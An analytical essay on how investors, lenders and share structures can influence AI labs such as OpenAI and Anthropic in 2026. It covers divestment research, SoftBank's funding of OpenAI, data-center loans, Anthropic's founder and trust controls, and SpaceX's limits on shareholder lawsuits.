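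A falling share price doesn't always raise a company's cost of equity, which is the yearly return that investors expect for holding its shares. Suppose a share costs $100 and investors expect it to be worth $110 in a year, a return of 10%. If some of them sell for ethical reasons and the price drops to $98, a buyer who still expects $110 will expect a return of 12.2%. The company now has to offer new shareholders that higher return, so it may turn down a data center that would return 11%. But if the price drops to $98 because investors now expect the share to be worth only $107.80 in a year, the expected return is still 10% and the cost of equity hasn't changed. Most of the falls in AI shares in 2026 look more like the second case, although either kind of fall might worry directors.

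### Research on divestment

Economists have studied the first two steps mainly through ethical divestment, where investors sell the shares of companies they disapprove of. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded that divestment changes the cost of capital too little to affect what companies build. Ethical investors would need over 80% of all investable wealth to raise it by more than one percentage point. Companies that joined or left an ethical share index showed no detectable change in their cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to keep their shares and use their votes.

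Their reasoning is that when some investors refuse to own a company, the others have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Investors with 10% of all the money sell every AI-related share. These shares make up 30% of the market. The part of their risk that other shares don't have in common is 0.6 times the risk of the whole market (measured as variance), and investors expect shares to return 5% a year more than safe bonds. The cost of equity for AI companies then rises by:

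5% × (10% ÷ 90%) × 30% × 0.6 = 0.1%

On a $10 billion data center, that comes to $10 million a year, which wouldn't stop anyone from building it. To cause a rise of one percentage point, the sellers would need about 53% of all the money.

Other research suggests larger effects. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) that each dollar moved into the stock market raises the market's total value by about five dollars, because many funds follow fixed rules and few investors will trade against a trend. If so, selling moves prices much more than the standard model predicts. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk's *The Price of Sin* (2009) found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had higher returns than comparable companies, as we'd expect if many institutions avoid them. But David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited*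 (2017) attributes the difference to ordinary features of these companies, such as high profitability.

Lenders probably have more power than shareholders, because a company can go years without selling new shares but has to keep replacing its loans. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024), Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that stopped lending to the coal industry. Coal companies that relied on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close facilities, so they evidently couldn't replace all of the money.

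### SoftBank's falls and OpenAI's money

SoftBank is a good test because its shares are the closest publicly traded substitute for OpenAI shares. SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by October 2026 and owned about 13% of it, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026).

*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 26 June after news that OpenAI might not list until 2027. OpenAI's business was no worse than the day before, but SoftBank owns stakes in hundreds of private companies that are hard to value. A listing would have given its OpenAI stake a clear market price, according to a strategist quoted in 杨's *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银*. The delay wasn't the only cause of the fall, since investors were selling technology companies generally and the Nikkei index of Japanese shares lost 4.2% that day.

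Five days later, SoftBank paid OpenAI another $10 billion. It had agreed to make three such payments, in April, July and October, and it made all of them, so the fall in its share price did not stop it from funding OpenAI. The shares had fallen in June on reports that OpenAI might delay its listing, so if anything the lab influenced the market. The market may also have influenced the lab. *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advisers had warned that volatile technology shares could reduce demand for a listing.

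SoftBank's lenders were harder to satisfy. In the spring, SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion with its OpenAI shares as security. It lowered the target to $6 billion, but the talks had stalled by June. Colliander (2026) describes the reasons as unclear in *Softbanks miljardlån kopplat till OpenAI har kört fast*. In July, SoftBank reopened the talks and offered the banks a guarantee, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. A guarantee lets the lenders make SoftBank itself repay them if the OpenAI shares turn out to be worth too little. SoftBank signed a $10 billion loan in August.

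By September the banks were more willing to lend. SoftBank asked for $10 billion for its OpenAI investment and got $11.87 billion from about 20 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. On 14 September, the day the loan was reported, SoftBank's shares again fell by as much as 13%. Shareholders and lenders can judge the same company very differently, partly because lenders only need it to survive and repay them.

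SoftBank's shares fell even more sharply on 20 November, by as much as 16.6%. By then SoftBank had made all three payments to OpenAI and joined its next funding round.

### Amazon's spending

Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it published its third-quarter results on 29 October. SOC Investment Group cites this fall in its request for figures on AI returns. Investors were objecting to Amazon's spending, so this case is closer to the mechanism than SoftBank's fall in June. Amazon is also more exposed to investors' opinions than it used to be, because it now spends more cash than its business brings in.

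There is no public sign that Amazon has cut its support for Anthropic since then. The $15 billion Amazon may still have to pay depends on computing milestones, not on Amazon's share price. After its listing, Anthropic could easily have carried on without that money.

### The autumn sell-off and OpenAI's private round

AI shares fell heavily from October into December 2026. By 6 November, Nvidia was down 21.4% in a month, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. OpenAI was trying to raise money privately at the time, and its terms got worse as the talks went on:

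| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Size of the round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion offered by investors; $1.5 trillion reportedly wanted by OpenAI | Not settled |
| Early October | $1.4 trillion | $30 billion or more |
| 22 October | $1.25 trillion | Up to $30 billion |
| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion received, up to $20 billion in total |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputes the highest figure and says it came from a media report. Investors had offered a $1.2 trillion valuation before the October sell-off began (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). The final valuation was only slightly higher, so OpenAI may simply have asked for too much. The Financial Times learned from documents that some investors had resisted the $1.4 trillion price (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

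The smaller size is better evidence that the stock market mattered. OpenAI reduced its fundraising plan after investors sold AI shares on public markets, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026). Private investors could also compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which was about to list. Some had lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). They would naturally want to pay less for OpenAI too.

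The lower price by itself cost OpenAI's existing owners very little. To raise $20 billion, it has to give new investors this much of the company:

At $1.4 trillion: $20 billion ÷ $1,420 billion = 1.4%

At $1.25 trillion: $20 billion ÷ $1,270 billion = 1.6%

Having $10 billion less to spend is a bigger problem, but OpenAI hasn't announced that it will train fewer models or build less because of it. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, and during the October talks it was negotiating for more capacity in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI probably raised less money than it would have without the sell-off, but there is no evidence yet that the sell-off changed what it builds or how carefully it tests its models.

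### Lenders and the data centers built for OpenAI

OpenAI rents much of its computing capacity from companies that borrow to build data centers, so nervous lenders could slow OpenAI down without dealing with it directly. The best example is Project Jupiter, a huge data center site in New Mexico. The site is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Banks lent $18 billion for it in 2025, and the investment firm Blue Owl put in billions more.

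In September 2026, banks were offering to sell parts of that loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. They had planned to pass more of it on to other investors but couldn't find enough buyers, as 高 reports in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. The developers already had their money, so the banks bore the loss. But the next borrower would have to pay more. Suppose the loan lasts five more years and pays 7% interest. (The real terms aren't public.) Someone who buys it at 90 cents and gets back a full dollar earns about 9.6% a year. If lenders wanted the same return on a new $18 billion loan, the extra interest would be:

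$18 billion × (9.6% − 7%) = about $470 million a year

That increase is 26 times the 0.1 percentage points in the divestment example, and a developer might well delay a building because of it.

Oracle then tried to put off some payments by sending the developer a notice of force majeure, a legal term for events outside a company's control, and reserving the right to delay its rent. By then, Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, according to *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026). But the main reason for the notice seems to have been local. New Mexicans had opposed the project since at least 2025, and the state's land commissioner had rejected part of the plans over the summer. Oracle says the project is on schedule. If OpenAI gets its capacity late, permit problems will explain the delay better than pressure from investors.

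In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had refused to fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Lenders had asked for stricter terms as Oracle's debts grew. Oracle responded that the developer had chosen another investor and that the work was on schedule, so one investor's refusal evidently wasn't enough to stop the project.

### Can private money replace public money?

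The Michigan case illustrates the main objection to exit as a strategy, which is that other investors will provide the money. OpenAI's autumn funding round also supports this objection. The company raised $11 billion at a valuation almost 50% higher than in March, even though stock-market investors around the world were selling shares in AI companies. The round's investors included SoftBank, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Coatue and several venture capital firms. A sovereign wealth fund with no outside shareholders can ignore a month of falling prices on Nasdaq.

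But $11 billion doesn't go very far at a frontier lab. In July, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in from 2026 to 2030, according to an internal presentation that 高 describes. It would need about 25 rounds of $11 billion to cover that. Its $122 billion round in March was much larger, but private investors didn't supply most of it. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each:

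($50 billion + $30 billion + $30 billion) ÷ $122 billion = 90%

All three are listed companies, and SoftBank in particular has to borrow the money. It raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans between January and mid-September 2026, and sold bonds to pay its last $10 billion to OpenAI. Anyone who bought those bonds helped fund OpenAI.

The data centers depend on public markets even more. 高 notes that JPMorgan expects companies with good credit ratings to raise more than $2.1 trillion for them on the bond market over five years, and about $350 billion more to come from riskier bonds and loans. Private funds could not easily replace that money. A general loss of confidence among lenders could therefore slow the whole industry, but a small group of sellers can probably change nothing. An investor who wants to make labs safer by selling or withholding money can't arrange such a loss of confidence,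 or choose which projects the labs would cancel if one happened.

### Selling for returns and selling for safety

Investors who sell because AI costs too much may want something very different from investors who sell because it's dangerous. To win back the shareholders who sold in October, Amazon's directors could build fewer data centers, or they could press for faster revenue from the ones they have.

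Research on pollution gives some reason to worry about the second response. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023) that highly polluting companies tend to pollute more when raising money becomes more expensive for them. A company under financial pressure seeks quick cash from its existing plants and puts off investing in cleaner ones. A lab short of money might likewise skip a month of safety tests on a model it has already trained.

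The comparison with polluters is imperfect because polluting is usually the cheaper option, whereas training a much larger model is among the riskiest and most expensive things a lab can do. Higher financing costs could therefore lead a lab to train fewer new models, but also to take less care with its existing ones. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and it probably depends on how close the lab is to running out of cash.

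When Friar defended OpenAI's price on television in November, she said that business had grown 70% in a quarter and that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Her defense shows what OpenAI thought investors wanted to hear, but not that investors pushed it into advertising.

### Do markets price safety?

The clearest test so far came on Monday, 14 September 2026. Over the weekend, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of more capable models because of safety risks, and Sam Altman had backed him. Nvidia closed down 3.3% on Monday and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

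But Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose 1.4% to 2% that morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, explained that if AI progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centers and collect the profits from those they already have, while Nvidia loses sales. Investors seem to have been working out who would gain or lose from a slowdown rather than whether AI is safe. Investors worried mainly about an AI disaster would have had good reason to welcome the essay.

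Amodei's effect on technology shares that day is hard to isolate. Oil prices were rising, and traders put the chance of an interest rate increase that week at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Both can also lower technology share prices.

Some of the warnings had come out in the previous week, when one Anthropic researcher resigned over what he saw as a gamble with people's lives and another put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). Nobody seems to have linked a fall in share prices to those posts alone. A proper test would compare a partner's shares with those of similar companies just after news of a safety failure at its lab, ideally one that didn't threaten sales or lead to new regulation. No such study seems to have been published for OpenAI or Anthropic.

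Share prices are also a poor measure of the worst risks. An investor who expects a cyberattack to cost Microsoft $10 billion can avoid the loss by selling beforehand, but one who fears that AI will kill everyone gains nothing by selling, because if that happens they won't be alive to spend the money.

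## What changes when a lab lists its shares

A private lab can keep its accounts secret, ignore shareholder proposals and choose who owns its stock. The 2026 listings of Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX, suggest that stock-market investors lack influence for other reasons. Investors gained a lot of information and an easy way to sell, but outside investors in Anthropic lost the only board seat they could fill themselves, and SpaceX wrote rules that stop nearly all its shareholders from suing its directors on the company's behalf.

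### The founders' share at Anthropic

The public can buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
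| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Suppose a pension fund nominates someone who has run safety tests at another lab, and every Class A shareholder supports her. If the founders vote for another candidate, she loses by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The company can also sell more Class A stock without reducing the founders' 50.1% (Popular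 AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The people who bought shares in the offering would have been a small minority even without the founders' share. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for its public benefit work, which implies roughly 16.9 billion shares in all:

846.8 million ÷ 5% = 16.9 billion

1.127 billion ÷ 16.9 billion = 6.7%

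The exact number depends on when Anthropic calculated the 5%, but buyers in the offering can't own much more than this. Most of the other Class A shares belong to people who invested or worked there before the listing. As they sell, the public will own more of the company but will still have no more than 49.9% of the general vote.

Public shareholders could decide a vote if the co-founders disagreed, though this probably won't happen often. When most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes then favored a shareholder proposal, it would pass with 60% overall.

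The founders need very little stock to keep control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and, by Lichtenberg's account, can give away 98% of them without losing a say over the Class F share. The share lasts as long as at least three founders remain in the company that holds it, with a grace period of 90 days. Three founders who had each kept only 2% of their stock would own:

3 × 2% × 240 million = 14.4 million shares

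14.4 million ÷ 16.9 billion = 0.09%

Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% of the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that people who control a company but own little of it bear only a small part of the losses when they run it badly. At an ordinary company, that worry is mostly about money. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), because a founder may see value in a plan that investors don't yet understand. Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their stock, so they will have less to lose from a fall in the share price. That is reassuring if the price falls because they delayed a dangerous model, but if they are wrong about which models are dangerous, shareholders can't overrule them.

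Shareholders won't gain much when the founders leave, either. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, once the Class F share is gone. Class A holders could then win the three general seats, but probably not all at one annual meeting, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

### The trust's four seats

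The board has had seven seats since before the listing. loops described how shareholders and the trust filled them in early October, and Zinner describes the arrangement in the final prospectus:

| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | 2 | – |
| Preferred shareholders with votes | 1 | – |
| General vote, with 50.1% for the founders | – | 3 |
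| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4, with a check on one seat |

Anthropic's outside investors had more power over board seats when the company was private. Venture firms and funds with voting preferred stock used to elect their own director, Yasmin Razavi. She was still on the board in late October, but the founders can now decide whether she stays.

The trust is the one part of this structure that exists to protect people other than shareholders. Anthropic says it wanted directors to balance investors' interests against its public benefit purpose when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can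 renew without limit. They choose new trustees without shareholder involvement, after notifying the board's nominating committee.

According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence Anthropic mainly through the directors they choose. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support that view, although they could choose directors who know more about AI safety than they do.

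One of the trust's four seats has a special rule. If the trust wants to fill this "designated" seat, or remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). This matters more than a check on a single seat normally would:

3 founder-controlled seats + 1 designated seat = 4 of 7

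The founders and employees together could stop the trust from forming a majority that the founders opposed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", one in which a single holder controls the election of directors.

Mowshowitz reads the rule the same way, as a way for the founders and employees to overrule the trust. Employees might use it to defend safety, because many joined Anthropic for its mission. But most own stock, and a director who delays a model could cost them a lot of money. In 2023, OpenAI's employees backed Sam Altman against a board that had, at least nominally, put the mission first.

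Anthropic also warned buyers that decisions it makes for safety may hurt its financial results. Its status as a public benefit corporation gives it some legal room to make such decisions, and the warning means investors can't claim they weren't told. It is less clear how often Anthropic will make them. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company told investors that it won't slow down the most advanced work unilaterally, and that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research.

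### The terms at SpaceX

Elon Musk was set to hold 42.5% of SpaceX's equity and 83.8% of its votes after the offering, according to To Vima. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's amended registration statement (*S-1/A*). Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so removing him would require his own vote.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. SpaceX is unusual because it also limited what shareholders can do without winning a vote:

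| What a shareholder might want to do | Anthropic (Delaware) | SpaceX (Texas) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | No minimum stake for most claims | Own at least 3% of the shares |
| Join other investors in a class action | Possible | Waived in the bylaws |
| Have a judge and jury hear a claim for damages | Possible in federal court | Arbitration instead, with a jury waiver |
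| File a shareholder proposal | Own $25,000 of stock for a year, or less for longer | Own $1 million of stock or 3% for six months, and solicit holders of 67% of the votes |

SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A year later, Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they bring a derivative suit. It also gives directors stronger legal protection and narrows shareholders' right to inspect records, as The Texas Lawbook explains. At the $1.77 trillion valuation in the offering, the threshold comes to:

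3% × $1.77 trillion = $53 billion

Alphabet, like Musk, probably owns enough of SpaceX to meet the threshold for suing, since its stake was worth about $94 billion at the end of June. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* reports that a coalition of pension officials thought it likely that only Musk could meet it. (Deminor helps investors bring lawsuits, so it has an interest here.) But a fund that wanted to sue over poor oversight of xAI would have to persuade Alphabet to join, and Alphabet competes with xAI and has made a great deal of money from SpaceX's shares.

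A small shareholder could not bring the kind of lawsuit at SpaceX that delayed Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. A man who owned nine Tesla shares sued over the package when Tesla was still a Delaware company. He won in 2024, and although the Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, the case had held it up for years.

Arbitration mostly affects shareholders who say SpaceX misled them. Suppose false statements about xAI cost someone with 100 shares $3,000. Recovering that money wouldn't pay for a lawyer and an expert witness. In an ordinary class action, thousands of people with the same complaint share those costs. Under SpaceX's bylaws, each would have to bring a separate claim. If more than three similar claims arrive within three years, all but the first have to wait, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class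 Actions*. The first result suggests what the other claims are worth but doesn't bind them.

Courts have not yet settled whether SpaceX may impose these terms. The company seems to have prepared for a partial defeat, because its bylaws contain the class-action waiver and the choice of forum as separate rules. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), these two rules could matter more than the arbitration requirement if courts uphold them. SpaceX admitted in its prospectus that the terms may discourage lawsuits against the company and its directors.

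The proposal rule looks easier than it is. Many funds own $1 million of SpaceX stock. But a filer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, and everyone except Musk has only about 16%:

100% − 83.8% = 16.2%

Anyone who wants SpaceX to publish a report on xAI's safety tests therefore has to ask Musk for his vote.

Investors objected before the shares began trading. Fortune (2026) reported in May that New York and California pension officials had complained in a letter about hurdles to shareholder proposals and contested elections. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) has supported one vote per share since 1985. Three days before the listing, it sent SpaceX a letter about the voting structure, arbitration and the Texas terms. Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that the combination "closes the voting door, the courthouse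 door and the proposal door". SOC Investment Group and Senator Elizabeth Warren also issued warnings.

SpaceX doesn't seem to have changed any of these terms in response. The arbitration and class-action rules were still in its bylaws after trading began. The company raised $75 billion anyway, and its shares rose 19% on the first day. The objectors could have refused to buy, but enough other investors did buy.

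### What shareholders gained

The clearest gain from listing is information. Before October 2026, outsiders had to guess at Anthropic's finances from Amazon's and Alphabet's accounts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's own filing as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It also recorded a loss of about $80 billion because the rising value of its stock made its convertible notes more expensive on paper. Amazon held such notes, so the same rise could increase both Anthropic's reported loss and the reported value of Amazon's holdings.

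The listing also led Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which it had been free to do since 2023. Four days before Anthropic published it, the Wall Street Journal was still complaining that its terms were secret, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

An independent accounting firm has to audit Anthropic's annual accounts, and the company must keep its description of major risks up to date. The risks in its filing include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But accounting rules don't require a lab to report what it spends on safety tests or how its models performed on them, so shareholders will learn much more about Anthropic's cloud spending than about its safety work.

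Liability could make what Anthropic does publish more reliable. Suppose that it had written in the prospectus that outside experts test every model before release, when it had in fact released two without any tests. The truth comes out and the shares fall from $83 to $60. Buyers in the offering could claim up to:

1.127 billion × ($83 − $60) = $25.9 billion

That is 22% of the roughly $117 billion the company kept from the share sales. Investors who sued wouldn't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, although the company could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall. The federal law that shields many companies' forecasts from lawsuits doesn't apply to initial public offerings, though courts have a similar doctrine for forecasts that come with specific warnings. A company facing this kind of liability has a good reason to check its safety claims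 before publishing them, but also a reason to make fewer of them or keep them vague.

SpaceX's shareholders have the same federal right on paper, but would have to exercise it individually. Anthropic would find it hard to copy those terms without leaving Delaware, which Bloomberg Government reports SpaceX had to do.

Proposals will take longer to arrive. The federal rule asks for $25,000 of stock held for at least a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, so someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading can't file until November 2027. By then, the SEC may have rescinded the rule. Investors who already had voting shares might be able to file sooner. The founders can defeat any proposal, but they can't hide how other shareholders voted. If a request for a report on dangerous capabilities got 20% of the total, its support among Class A shares would be:

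20% ÷ 49.9% = 40%

That would embarrass a company that sells itself on safety, though perhaps not enough to change its mind.

Shareholders can now sell at a public price, too. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, two days after Anthropic set the offering price, according to Zinner. A low share price would hurt the company mainly if it needed to sell more stock, and it won't need to soon. It has about $248 billion from its earlier cash and the share sales, against $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. But its commitments over the longer term are around $900 billion, mostly for computing:

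$900 billion − $248 billion = $652 billion

Anthropic has to get that money from customers, lenders or shareholders, on top of its other costs. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. If growth slows, investors who refuse to buy more stock in 2029 could have much more influence than those who vote at the 2027 annual meeting.

### Suing over the public benefit

A listing makes one kind of lawsuit far cheaper to start. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders who sue over the balance of profit and mission need 2% of a private company's shares, but in a listed company $2 million of stock is enough if that is less. The last valuation of Anthropic as a private company was $965 billion, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November:

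Private: 2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion

Listed: $2 million ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares

The amount of stock that investors need to sue Anthropic fell by a factor of almost 10,000 when the company listed its shares. While it was private, only a few investors held enough, including Amazon and Google, which wanted to sell it more computing power. Now 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue together. Non-voting shares also count, because the statute refers to outstanding shares and doesn't require them to have votes.

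Suppose Anthropic releases a model even though its safety staff recommended a three-month delay, and some shareholders sue. If the minutes show that the directors read the staff's report, discussed who might get hurt and decided the risk was small, the shareholders will almost certainly lose, because the law protects informed and disinterested decisions. They would have a better case if the board never saw the report, or if the minutes showed that it considered only revenue.

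Shareholders who bring a derivative suit must first either ask the board to act or convince the court that at least half of the directors couldn't consider that request impartially. In late October, the trust had chosen three of Anthropic's six sitting directors, which should make those three look independent. The shareholders must also have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging, so someone who reads about a bad release can't then buy $2 million of shares and bring a derivative suit over it.

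If the shareholders won, a court could declare that the board had failed in its duty and order it to consider the matter properly, or block a decision not yet carried out. The lawsuit could also reveal internal documents. But the court wouldn't set a safety standard or choose new directors. Delaware law makes it very hard to collect damages from directors for failing to balance these interests if they had no conflict of interest. People harmed by a model couldn't sue to enforce this duty unless they owned enough stock.

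No shareholders seem to have won such a suit, so nobody knows how demanding a Delaware judge would be. The duty also covers profit, so a hedge fund with $2 million of stock could argue that Anthropic gave profit too little weight when it turned down a military contract. That is a small sum for a hedge fund, and investors who want higher returns generally have more money for lawyers than people who worry about AI safety.

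Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. A private company can choose to share this report only with its shareholders. At Anthropic, anyone with one share can now get it, and shareholders could use a weak report as evidence in a lawsuit or as the subject of a shareholder proposal.

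### Why OpenAI stayed private

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so. Ma quotes him as saying that the company had a lot to do, including working out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) noted in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown sharply over the preceding days. Two days later, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman had also told Fortune the company wouldn't rush.

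A lab that lists its shares arguably finds it harder to change its plans, because it has to tell buyers how it expects to grow. If OpenAI went public and governments then asked it to pause its most advanced training, its new shareholders would lose money, and some would sue over what it had told them about growth. A private company can explain a change of plan to a few dozen large investors.

Safety can't have been OpenAI's only reason for waiting. News that it might delay its listing until 2027 came out in June, well before the September alarm, and its advisers had already warned that volatile technology shares could reduce demand. OpenAI could also still raise money privately. Dario Amodei expressed at least as much concern in public as Altman, yet Anthropic listed two months later. The two companies faced the same risks but made opposite decisions, which suggests that finances and timing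 mattered a lot.

A listing wouldn't give the public much power at OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. But it might weaken the Foundation, even before any shares were sold. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed in June worried that if OpenAI's structure led buyers to offer a low price, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the October 2025 agreement. The interviewee said that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

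Anthropic's offering is some evidence against this worry. Investors paid $93.5 billion for shares in a company where they can't elect anyone and a trust with no financial interest picks most of the board. Ritter's data are further evidence. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4. The structure probably didn't produce those returns, since strong companies can demand more control, but buyers evidently tolerate it. If OpenAI asks for looser terms before a listing in 2027, the attorneys general could point out that Anthropic didn't need them.

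### Does a listing make a lab more careful?

Supporters of listing can point to what Anthropic had to publish in October. Analysts, journalists and competitors now check its filings for mistakes, and its executives can be sued if they mislead investors. If scrutiny makes companies behave better, Anthropic should become somewhat more careful. OpenAI, whose draft is still confidential, would too if it listed.

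The opposing view is that shareholders mostly scrutinize profits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz still calls this "not good growth". In a survey of about 400 finance executives, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal found that 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target (*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, 2005). Safety testing is similarly easy to cut, because customers won't notice a missing test until something goes wrong. The founders have enough votes to keep their jobs after a bad quarter, but they still have to pay employees partly in stock, and employees can see its price every day.

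A listing can also change who works at a company. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that went public with similar ones that withdrew their offerings, often because the Nasdaq index had fallen. Those that went public produced less influential patents afterward, and many of their skilled inventors left. Safety researchers who can now sell their Anthropic shares may leave too. Some might speak more freely once they no longer depend on the company for their wealth.

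The closest evidence on harm to outsiders is about pollution. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared American companies' greenhouse gas emissions and environmental penalties in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones, but private companies backed by professional investors, such as private equity firms, were no different from listed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken tens of billions of dollars from professional investors long before either considered listing. Much of the pressure for profit probably came with that money, in which case a listing changes less than either side of this debate expects.

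Corporate law scholars have doubted for some time that unusual structures can withstand that pressure. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School raised the problem after OpenAI's board crisis, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He returned to it in November 2026 on a podcast with Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, where he discussed Anthropic's filing as an experiment in corporate governance. An academic paper that Fortune covered in June argues that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but that neither resolves the conflict between mission and profit.

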